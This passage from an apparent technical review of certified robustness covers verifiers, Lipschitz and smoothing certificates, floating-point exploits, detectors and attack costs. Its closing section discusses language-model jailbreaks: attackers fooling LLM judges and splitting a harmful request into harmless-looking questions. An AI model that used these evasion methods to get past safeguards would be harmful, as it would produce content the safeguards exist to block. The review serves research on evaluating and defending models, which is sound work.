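The collision-avoidance problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The VGG16 result is impressive for a network of that size, but some of the 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel. The table also can't show how difficulty depends on input dimension, because the benchmarks differ in network type and perturbation size. Several benchmarks also leave out the easy cases. For example, the transformer problems exclude images that a simple bound could verify or on which an attack succeeded.

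A benchmark based on certified training gives a better idea of what share of ordinary test images a verifier can handle. Certified training makes proofs easier by including the bounds from interval arithmetic in the training loss. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for l-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10:

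| Limit and network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network's robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network seems less robust, but the verifier ran out of time too often to show which is better. At 8/255, the verifier decides nearly every case, but the networks classify only 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with nearly 94% for the network with the record accuracy under attack. No comparable proof exists for that network.

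### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A verifier analyses a trained network one image at a time. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known in advance, certifying an image takes only one run of the network and one division.

Suppose a network computes one score per class and picks the highest. If its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is L, a perturbation of length r moves the whole list of scores by at most Lr. The attacker needs to close the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. Moving each by Lr/√2 uses up the full distance Lr and closes a gap of √2 · Lr. The answer therefore can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

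*margin / (√2 · L).*

If L = 1, an image with a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.354. It is therefore certified at 36/255 (about 0.141), a radius researchers commonly test, and at 72/255 (0.282), but not at 108/255 (0.424).

It is hard to prove a small value of L. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers always gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, they cancel and the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which reduces the certified radius for a margin of 0.5 to less than a millionth.

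Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, are especially useful because they keep the product bound tight. But keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which for years limited such networks to modest sizes.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this computation and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. They update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which they approximate well with a few terms of a series. To combine neighbouring parts of an image, they shift some channels by one position. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. For the nonlinear steps, they take absolute values in some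 channels, which never increases the distance between two points.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated training images | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger network does better at the smallest radius but worse at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised all the figures.

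On ImageNet, their two-billion-parameter network classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. The best earlier Lipschitz network certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with the help of generated images, which reduces the lead to half a point. The gain is clearer at radius 1, for which they trained a separate network. It certifies 22.4%, up from 14.2%, but its accuracy without an attack is only 41.0%.

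The 81.7% for CIFAR-10 can't be compared with robust accuracies for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per coordinate. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8 levels gives an l2 length of 443 levels, about 12 times the certified length of 36. If the attacker spreads 36 levels of l2 length evenly over all the coordinates, each changes by only 0.65 of a level. In a 224 by 224 colour image, each would change by 0.09 of a level.

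### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the classifier underneath. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, the vote can't change within an l2 distance of

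*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).*

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is again a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the winning label is "cat". An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and some copies leave the region that the classifier labels "cat". The worst case, which gives the formula, is the region that loses copies fastest among all those containing a share p of the original cloud. This is a half space whose flat edge is at right angles to the direction of the attack and lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. When the centre of the cloud reaches that edge, exactly half of the copies are still inside, so "cat" keeps its majority after any shorter move.

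Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a classifier's nearest error, but had to assume a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee for any boundary shape.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. Nobody knows p exactly, so the system estimates a lower bound from samples. Xia and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this only shows that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to about 4.35σ. A larger radius therefore needs stronger noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

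### The l-infinity limit

An l2 certificate of radius R also covers every perturbation that changes each of the d coordinates by at most R/√d, because the l2 length of such a perturbation is at most R. The table shows this conversion for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99.

| Input dimension | l2 radius | l-infinity radius, in levels of 255 | Limit for any independent noise, in levels | σ needed for 8 levels |
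|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1.16 | 10.6 | 32 | 0.38 |
| 3,072 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 150,528 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

Dividing by √d might seem wasteful, since other kinds of noise could suit the l-infinity norm better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that they can't help much. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent, symmetric around zero and has standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and p₂ the share that get the runner-up. For the ℓp norms with p above 2, which lie between l2 and l-infinity, the largest radius anyone can certify from p₁ and p₂ is at most

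*σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).*

For l-infinity, 1/p is zero, so the radius shrinks as 1/√d. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the limit is 7.07σ/√d, about three times the radius Gaussian noise achieves. The table's fourth column gives this limit.

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the coordinates and changes its label when the total passes a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε moves the total by εd, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the vote. In the linear explanation of adversarial examples, small changes to many coordinates add up in the same way.

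This bound becomes loose when p₁ is close to 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a second bound for a family of noise distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. It stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers noise that is not independent between pixels. It shows that guaranteeing a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier requires noise whose standard deviation grows like √d in nearly every pixel. Blum, Dick and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the image as d grows.

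That conclusion depends on what the extra pixels contain. The last column of the table shows that certifying 8 levels at 224 by 224 pixels requires noise with σ = 5.2, five times the brightness range. But averaging blocks of 49 pixels shrinks such an image to 32 by 32 and divides the noise by 7, leaving σ = 0.75. This is the same noise needed to certify 8 levels on a 32 by 32 image. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, report a similar argument by Cohen and colleagues, that larger images tolerate more noise. So higher resolution by itself makes l-infinity certificates impossible only at a fixed noise level, though noise of 0.75 is already severe for a small photograph.

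The theorems also cover only certificates based on the label probabilities under one noise distribution. Kumari and colleagues describe double sampling, which also measures how often the classifier gives the winning label under a second distribution. Its designers proved that it can certify l2 radii that grow like √d, which would cancel the loss in converting to l-infinity, but it needs more computation.

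### Whether l2 certificates shrink too

Xia and colleagues state that l2 certificates from smoothing suffer from the same problem, and that their upper limit falls like 1/√d. They rely on a bound by Wu and colleagues, in which the certified radius is less than

*(5/√d) × (the radius of a ball that contains about a share p of the noise).*

The first factor does shrink like 1/√d. But the length of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ grows like σ√d, so the second factor grows at the same rate:

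| Input dimension | 5/√d | Radius containing 99% of the noise (σ = 0.5) | Upper bound | Actual certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.179 | 14.8 | 2.65 | 1.16 |
| 3,072 | 0.090 | 28.5 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| 150,528 | 0.013 | 195 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The bound and the certificate hardly change as the dimension grows. Xia and colleagues set σ to 1/√d in their graph of the supposed decline, so the noise weakens as d increases. Kumar and colleagues state that the l2 case has no such dependence on d.

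The classifier's accuracy under noise could still get worse in higher dimensions, which would lower p. Xia and colleagues' own results for ordinary smoothing show no consistent decline:

| Dataset and method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dual smoothing | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary smoothing | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
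| ImageNet, dual smoothing | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |

From radius 0.5 upwards, certified accuracy in the table is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 49 times as many coordinates per image and 100 times as many labels. At radius 0.25 it is slightly lower (58.6% compared with 60.5% for ordinary smoothing). The datasets and networks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that higher dimension helps. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that an l2 distance of 1 is about seven times smaller relative to the length of the larger image.

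#### Splitting the image in two

The dual smoothing in the table is Xia and colleagues' proposed remedy. It divides each two-by-two block of pixels along its diagonals, which produces two half-images that look much alike. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the system adds up the two sets of votes. If both halves give the winning label a share p, the certified radius is

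*√2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(p),*

about 41% more than for ordinary smoothing with the same σ and p. The attacker has to move the two halves by a combined distance of 2σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The shortest way is to split the distance equally, and because the halves share no pixels, the total l2 length is then √2 times the length in each half.

The factor √2 is the same for every d, so dual smoothing does not remove any effect that grows with dimension. Ordinary smoothing could in principle gain as much. If neighbouring pixels were identical, averaging each pair in a full image with noise of √2σ would reduce the noise to σ, giving the same information as a half-image with noise of σ. Both methods would then certify the same radius.

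Dual smoothing improves most of the measured results, by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 3.6 points on ImageNet. Some of this improvement may come from combining two classifiers, each of which processes 100,000 noisy copies. The ImageNet results come from only 500 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

Smoothing certifies at least 38% of ImageNet images at radius 1, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one run of the network, and Kumari and colleagues point out that the computation for smoothing is a serious obstacle for systems that have to react immediately, such as self-driving cars.

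Neither method offers much protection against changes of 8 levels per coordinate on large images. On CIFAR-10, such a perturbation has an l2 length of up to 1.74. Xia and colleagues' best version, which also removes noise with a generative model, certifies 29.8% of images at radius 1.5 and 21.1% at radius 2, both below the 35.49% for the network with certified training. On a 224 by 224 image, the maximum length rises to 12.2, while ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.9.

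### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves only that an answer is stable. On a test set, researchers know the labels and can check whether certified answers are also correct. A new photograph has no known label, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to certifying correctness without one. LipNeXt is wrong on 43% of ImageNet test images, and some of those wrong answers may have certificates.

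Each certificate also covers only one input and one threat model. The certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often new images of the same kind will get certificates, but each new image needs its own. Computing a certificate takes one run of the network with a Lipschitz bound, 100,000 or more runs with smoothing, and sometimes over 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier.

Certificates from smoothing can also be wrong by chance. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the sampling may overestimate p, and therefore the radius, for up to one image in 1,000 on average, or about ten in a test set of 10,000. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable for critical security applications. A developer can reduce it by requiring a higher confidence level, but that means using more samples or accepting smaller radii.

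Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. Three tools made mistakes on a benchmark whose correct answers the organisers know in advance, because it turns logical formulas into networks, much as the hardness proofs do.

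Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, because the organisers usually have to wait for another tool to refute them. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for such networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal wrong proofs, because they removed most of the images with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

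### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

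Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit a verifier's floating-point error. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network that someone else had trained. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

A Lipschitz certificate can fail in the same way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with one input x and two tiny weights, whose scores are *tiny · x* and *−tiny · x*. The sign of x determines the network's answer, so inputs near zero are not robust. Because of rounding, an earlier certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 for the difference between the scores. Dividing any margin by zero gives an infinite radius, so the certifier would have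 declared every nonzero input perfectly robust. The paper's own certifier, which has a machine-checked proof, calculates a safe bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² instead.

Even if a certifier bounds the rounding errors in its own calculation, its proof does not cover the network as it runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the operations on the computer where they run and change their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier tested. A proof for the deployed network would have to cover all the ways its hardware might carry out the calculation, which the researchers argue takes much more computation.

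These failures matter most when a network's supplier is untrustworthy or an input lies extremely close to the edge of what the proof covers. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margins of an honestly trained network, so a developer can often allow for them by claiming a slightly smaller radius. That reduction also needs a proof, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for Lipschitz certificates.

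The competition's organisers had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding affects the result. Earlier rules allowed small violations of the stated limits, so in principle one tool could get credit for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same claim. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a different computer could still change the result in the closest cases.

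## Guarantees that tolerate some failures

Most developers can tolerate a few wrong answers, so one who can't certify a network might promise something weaker, for example that only a tiny share of the inputs in each perturbation ball fail, that the system refuses suspicious inputs, or that an attack costs more than it earns. Such promises are much easier to keep against random errors than against an attacker who searches for failures.

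### Bounding the share of a ball that fails

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how likely a random perturbation is to cause a failure, instead of asking whether any perturbation does. They argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so a probability below a threshold is good enough. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained networks to meet such a standard. A classifier f is probabilistically robust at an input x with label y if

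*P[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ,*

where δ is a random perturbation, for instance one drawn evenly from the ball, and ρ is the share of failures allowed.

This standard becomes easier to meet as the input dimension grows. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat. The table shows how far the boundary must be from the input, as a percentage of the ball's l2 radius, to keep failures below a given share of the ball.

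| Input dimension | At most 1 in 100 fails | At most 1 in a billion fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 23% | 55% |
| 3,072 | 4.2% | 11% |
| 150,528 | 0.6% | 1.5% |

A classifier of 224 by 224 colour images can therefore meet the one-in-a-billion standard even if an attacker can change its answer with a perturbation only 1.5% of the maximum permitted size.

Robey and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers that separate two Gaussian classes. If the classifier may fail on a positive fraction ρ of the perturbations around each input, the gap between the best robust error rate and the best ordinary error rate shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. If ρ is zero, the gap remains. For example, suppose the two classes are equally common, their centres are each two standard deviations from the boundary, and the perturbations fill a ball with a radius of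 one standard deviation. The ordinary error rate is 2.3%. Requiring robustness to the whole ball raises it to 15.9% in any dimension, but requiring it for 99% of the ball raises it only to 2.5% in 3,072 dimensions.

Robey and colleagues conclude that full robustness is too conservative, because a few rare perturbations account for nearly all of its drawbacks. But an attacker looks for those perturbations, so in high dimensions a guarantee that covers 99% of perturbations protects against attack hardly any better than ordinary accuracy does.

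Their experiments show the same thing. Their method draws random perturbations of each training image and trains on those with the highest loss. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 brightness levels:

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Images with at least 99% of the ball correct | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
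| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Of the ten methods in the comparison, probabilistic training did best on the 99% standard and worst under attack.

Researchers disagree about whether the share of failures matters for security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a classifier should only be easier to attack if its errors fill more of the input space. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a separate passage. The fast gradient sign method tries only one perturbation per image, a single point with no volume, yet it nearly always fools an undefended network. Goodfellow thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

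### When random error is the real risk

If nobody is attacking the network, a developer needs to know how likely it is to fail. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

Plain sampling would need billions of draws to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Webb and colleagues instead use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

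1. Draw, say, 1,000 random perturbations and keep the 10% whose scores are closest to a failure.
2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy at random without letting its score fall back below the cutoff.
3. Repeat until failures are common, and multiply the shares kept.

Nine rounds that each keep 10% correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. The method is partly a search because it follows the score and outputs any failures it finds. If it finds none, it gives only a statistical estimate, and it could miss a failure if the scores around it give no sign of it.

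Whether a failure probability is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, an error rate of one in a billion means about one wrong label a day across the fleet. That may be tolerable if the car checks several pictures before it acts, though errors on consecutive pictures are unlikely to be independent. The error rate also applies only to the kind of noise used in the test, and the perturbations caused by rain or glare are not spread evenly over a perturbation ball.

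### Refusing to answer

A system can refuse to answer instead of answering wrongly, as Counter-Attack does when it finds a different label nearby. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are closely related tasks. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier.

Suppose a detector is robust at x up to distance ε. It labels x correctly, and on every other input within ε it either gives the same label or refuses. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to ε/2:

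1. Run the detector on the input x′, which is at most ε/2 from x. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts x itself, which is close enough to x′. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

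Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε by refusing any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Ignoring computing time, the option to refuse therefore at most doubles the radius, in any number of dimensions. Certified results on CIFAR-10 fit this well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and a separate detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

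Searching a whole ball is infeasible, so the construction is mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's claim implied 75% robust accuracy at a radius where the best classifier had 30%. Another paper claimed robustness on handwritten digits at a radius larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. At that radius, an attacker can often substitute a real image of another digit.

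These claims could still be true if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr can't rule this out, but notes that nobody knows how to gain robustness that way and that lack of data seems to be the larger obstacle. Later attacks broke many of the detectors, including some that Carlini and Wagner tested.

### Certified detection and false alarms

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, developed a detector that doesn't need to search the ball if the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. To change the label, an attacker must close the gap between the top two scores before opening a new one in favour of the wrong label. The bound behind Lipschitz certificates also shows that a perturbation of l2 length ε can't open a new gap larger than √2 · Lε. A system that refuses every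 input whose gap is at most √2 · Lε therefore catches every successful attack up to ε.

The detector also refuses harmless inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, it refused 10.5% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each coordinate by only 2.3 brightness levels. Refusing inputs based on the network's own certificates gave 22% false alarms at ε = 0.1. But refusing inputs with small gaps is mathematically the same as refusing inputs whose Lipschitz certificate is shorter than ε, so the difference presumably comes from how the two methods calculate the radius. The guarantee holds only if the detector's more generous calculation is valid for this network.

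Even a 10.5% rate of refusing harmless inputs is high when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the system refuses about 105 harmless inputs for every attack it catches. Someone then has to sort the refused inputs, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that it is hard to tell an attack from a real input of an unfamiliar kind.

Ordinary networks have no useful known Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack in the main tests, but only 62–82% of these rejections had a formal certificate. The researchers could check the certificates because they had the original images, which a defender who receives an altered image does not have.

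The certified share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack designed to make the network more confident in the wrong label, the share on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 31%. A slower estimate raised it to at least 67%. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts changed the label and got past the detector. The method also works poorly for l-infinity attacks, where it rejected 90.5% of harmless CIFAR-10 images at a limit of just 2 levels.

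### Several checks in a row

If two independent checks each miss one random input in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. This usual argument for layered defences is correct for random inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that both checks miss.

Even a millionth of a perturbation ball can contain a huge number of inputs. The ball of 8 levels around a small colour image contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ inputs, so two independent checks that each miss one input in 1,000 would together still miss about 10³⁷⁷⁴. Reducing the expected number of missed inputs to one would take about 1,260 such checks.

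The missed inputs may also be close to the original. Suppose each check fails on inputs beyond a flat boundary, and random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate crosses that boundary once in 1,000 draws. If the checks fail independently, their boundaries are at right angles, and the distance from the original to the nearest input that every check misses grows only with the square root of the number of checks.

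| Independent checks | Random inputs missed | Shortest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 4.4σ |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.4σ |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 9.8σ |

In 3,072 dimensions, the random noise has a typical length of 55σ. Ten checks would make a random failure practically impossible, but an attack would still succeed with a perturbation less than a fifth of that length. The attacker can search for this perturbation by combining all the checks' scores into one objective, much as Carlini and Wagner combined a classifier with its detector.

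Layers stop an attacker if no input the attacker can produce gets past all of them. This is more likely when the checks use different information. Gilmer and colleagues mention the iPhone's face recognition, which uses a depth map as well as a picture, though attackers have reportedly fooled it. They also suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. A hidden command might still fool the speech recogniser, but the owner would notice it.

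### Making attempts expensive

A certificate has to rule out even failures that no attacker would ever find, but real attackers have limited time and money. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. For example, if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each failure gets the attacker's $20 account banned, a success costs about $20,000, which few people would pay to deliver one spam message.

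Query limits work similarly. Estimating a gradient one coordinate at a time takes 3,073 queries for a small colour image, so an attacker limited to 100 queries per account would need 31 accounts for a single step. But an attacker who has a copy of the model, or can train a good substitute, can develop the attack privately and submit only the finished version.

Such limits also give little protection if failures are common. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits, leaving the digits readable. A leading adversarially trained network made its first mistake after a median of six attempts, and the attack used no knowledge of the network.

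Defenders can also repair a system after an attack. If attackers have to commit to a method first, defenders can collect examples of it and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter designed to recognise deliberately misspelled words. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but it stopped a trick spammers were using. Companies likewise use malware classifiers that they expect skilled attackers to beat, because these still catch older malware or help experts sort suspicious files.

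Repair works best when single failures do little harm and the defender notices them quickly. Until the defender repairs the system, an attacker can reuse a successful input or share it. A system that could cause irreversible harm needs protection against the first successful attack, because repair would come too late.

### Whether small perturbations are a realistic threat

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on adversarial examples studies a game real attackers don't play. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small perturbation ball. They looked for a real system where the change had to be indistinguishable from the original and found no convincing case. Their examples of more realistic attackers have other constraints:

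| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep the content of a given original | Stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Deliver a payload | Send spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlock a stolen phone |

Researchers often worry about someone altering a stop sign so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it, but it is easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Designers need to make cars safe when signs are missing anyway.

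An attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. At the accuracies Robey and colleagues measured, this takes about 18 attempts on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but only about 6 against the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network would give more correct answers overall only if an attacker altered more than 18% of all inputs. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, but an error that an attacker chooses may do far more damage than others.

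Practitioners seem to share some of these doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study them. It also argues that the usual threat model doesn't motivate practitioners.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow also co-wrote, accepts that small-perturbation threat models are highly limited but defends them as a useful test, because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can usually do more. This argument holds only if realistic attackers can also make the small changes. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign, for example, can't control every pixel the camera records.

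According to the paper, adversarial attacks are also useful for testing reliability when there is no attacker. Random trials easily miss rare failures, so a strong adversarial search that finds none is much better evidence that chance events won't cause one. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether an attacker would make such small changes, as long as the perturbation ball covers the disturbances the system will meet.

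Goodfellow and colleagues intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped solutions would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions mostly haven't carried over. When Gilmer's group changed only the background pixels of handwritten digits, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell to zero.

### Problems with no perturbation ball

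Much of the field has since moved from image classifiers to language models. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. A jailbreak, for example, is a text that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The model should never produce such content, whatever the input, so there is no original input to measure a distance from, and any text counts as a possible attack.

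"Harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can be wrong, or an attacker can fool it. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

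Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. An image classifier, by contrast, has to recognise guacamole when it is there and never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the language model must never say.

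They acknowledge that companies' layered safeguards protect users and that newer models are generally harder to attack. But they see little progress in the worst case, and complicated or secret safeguards make the worst case harder to test. They recommend that scientific work focus on well-defined problems, and mention jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix as one possibility. If the prefix had 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible prefixes. Researchers could then state a guarantee over a fixed set of inputs again, though they would still need to define a harmful answer precisely.
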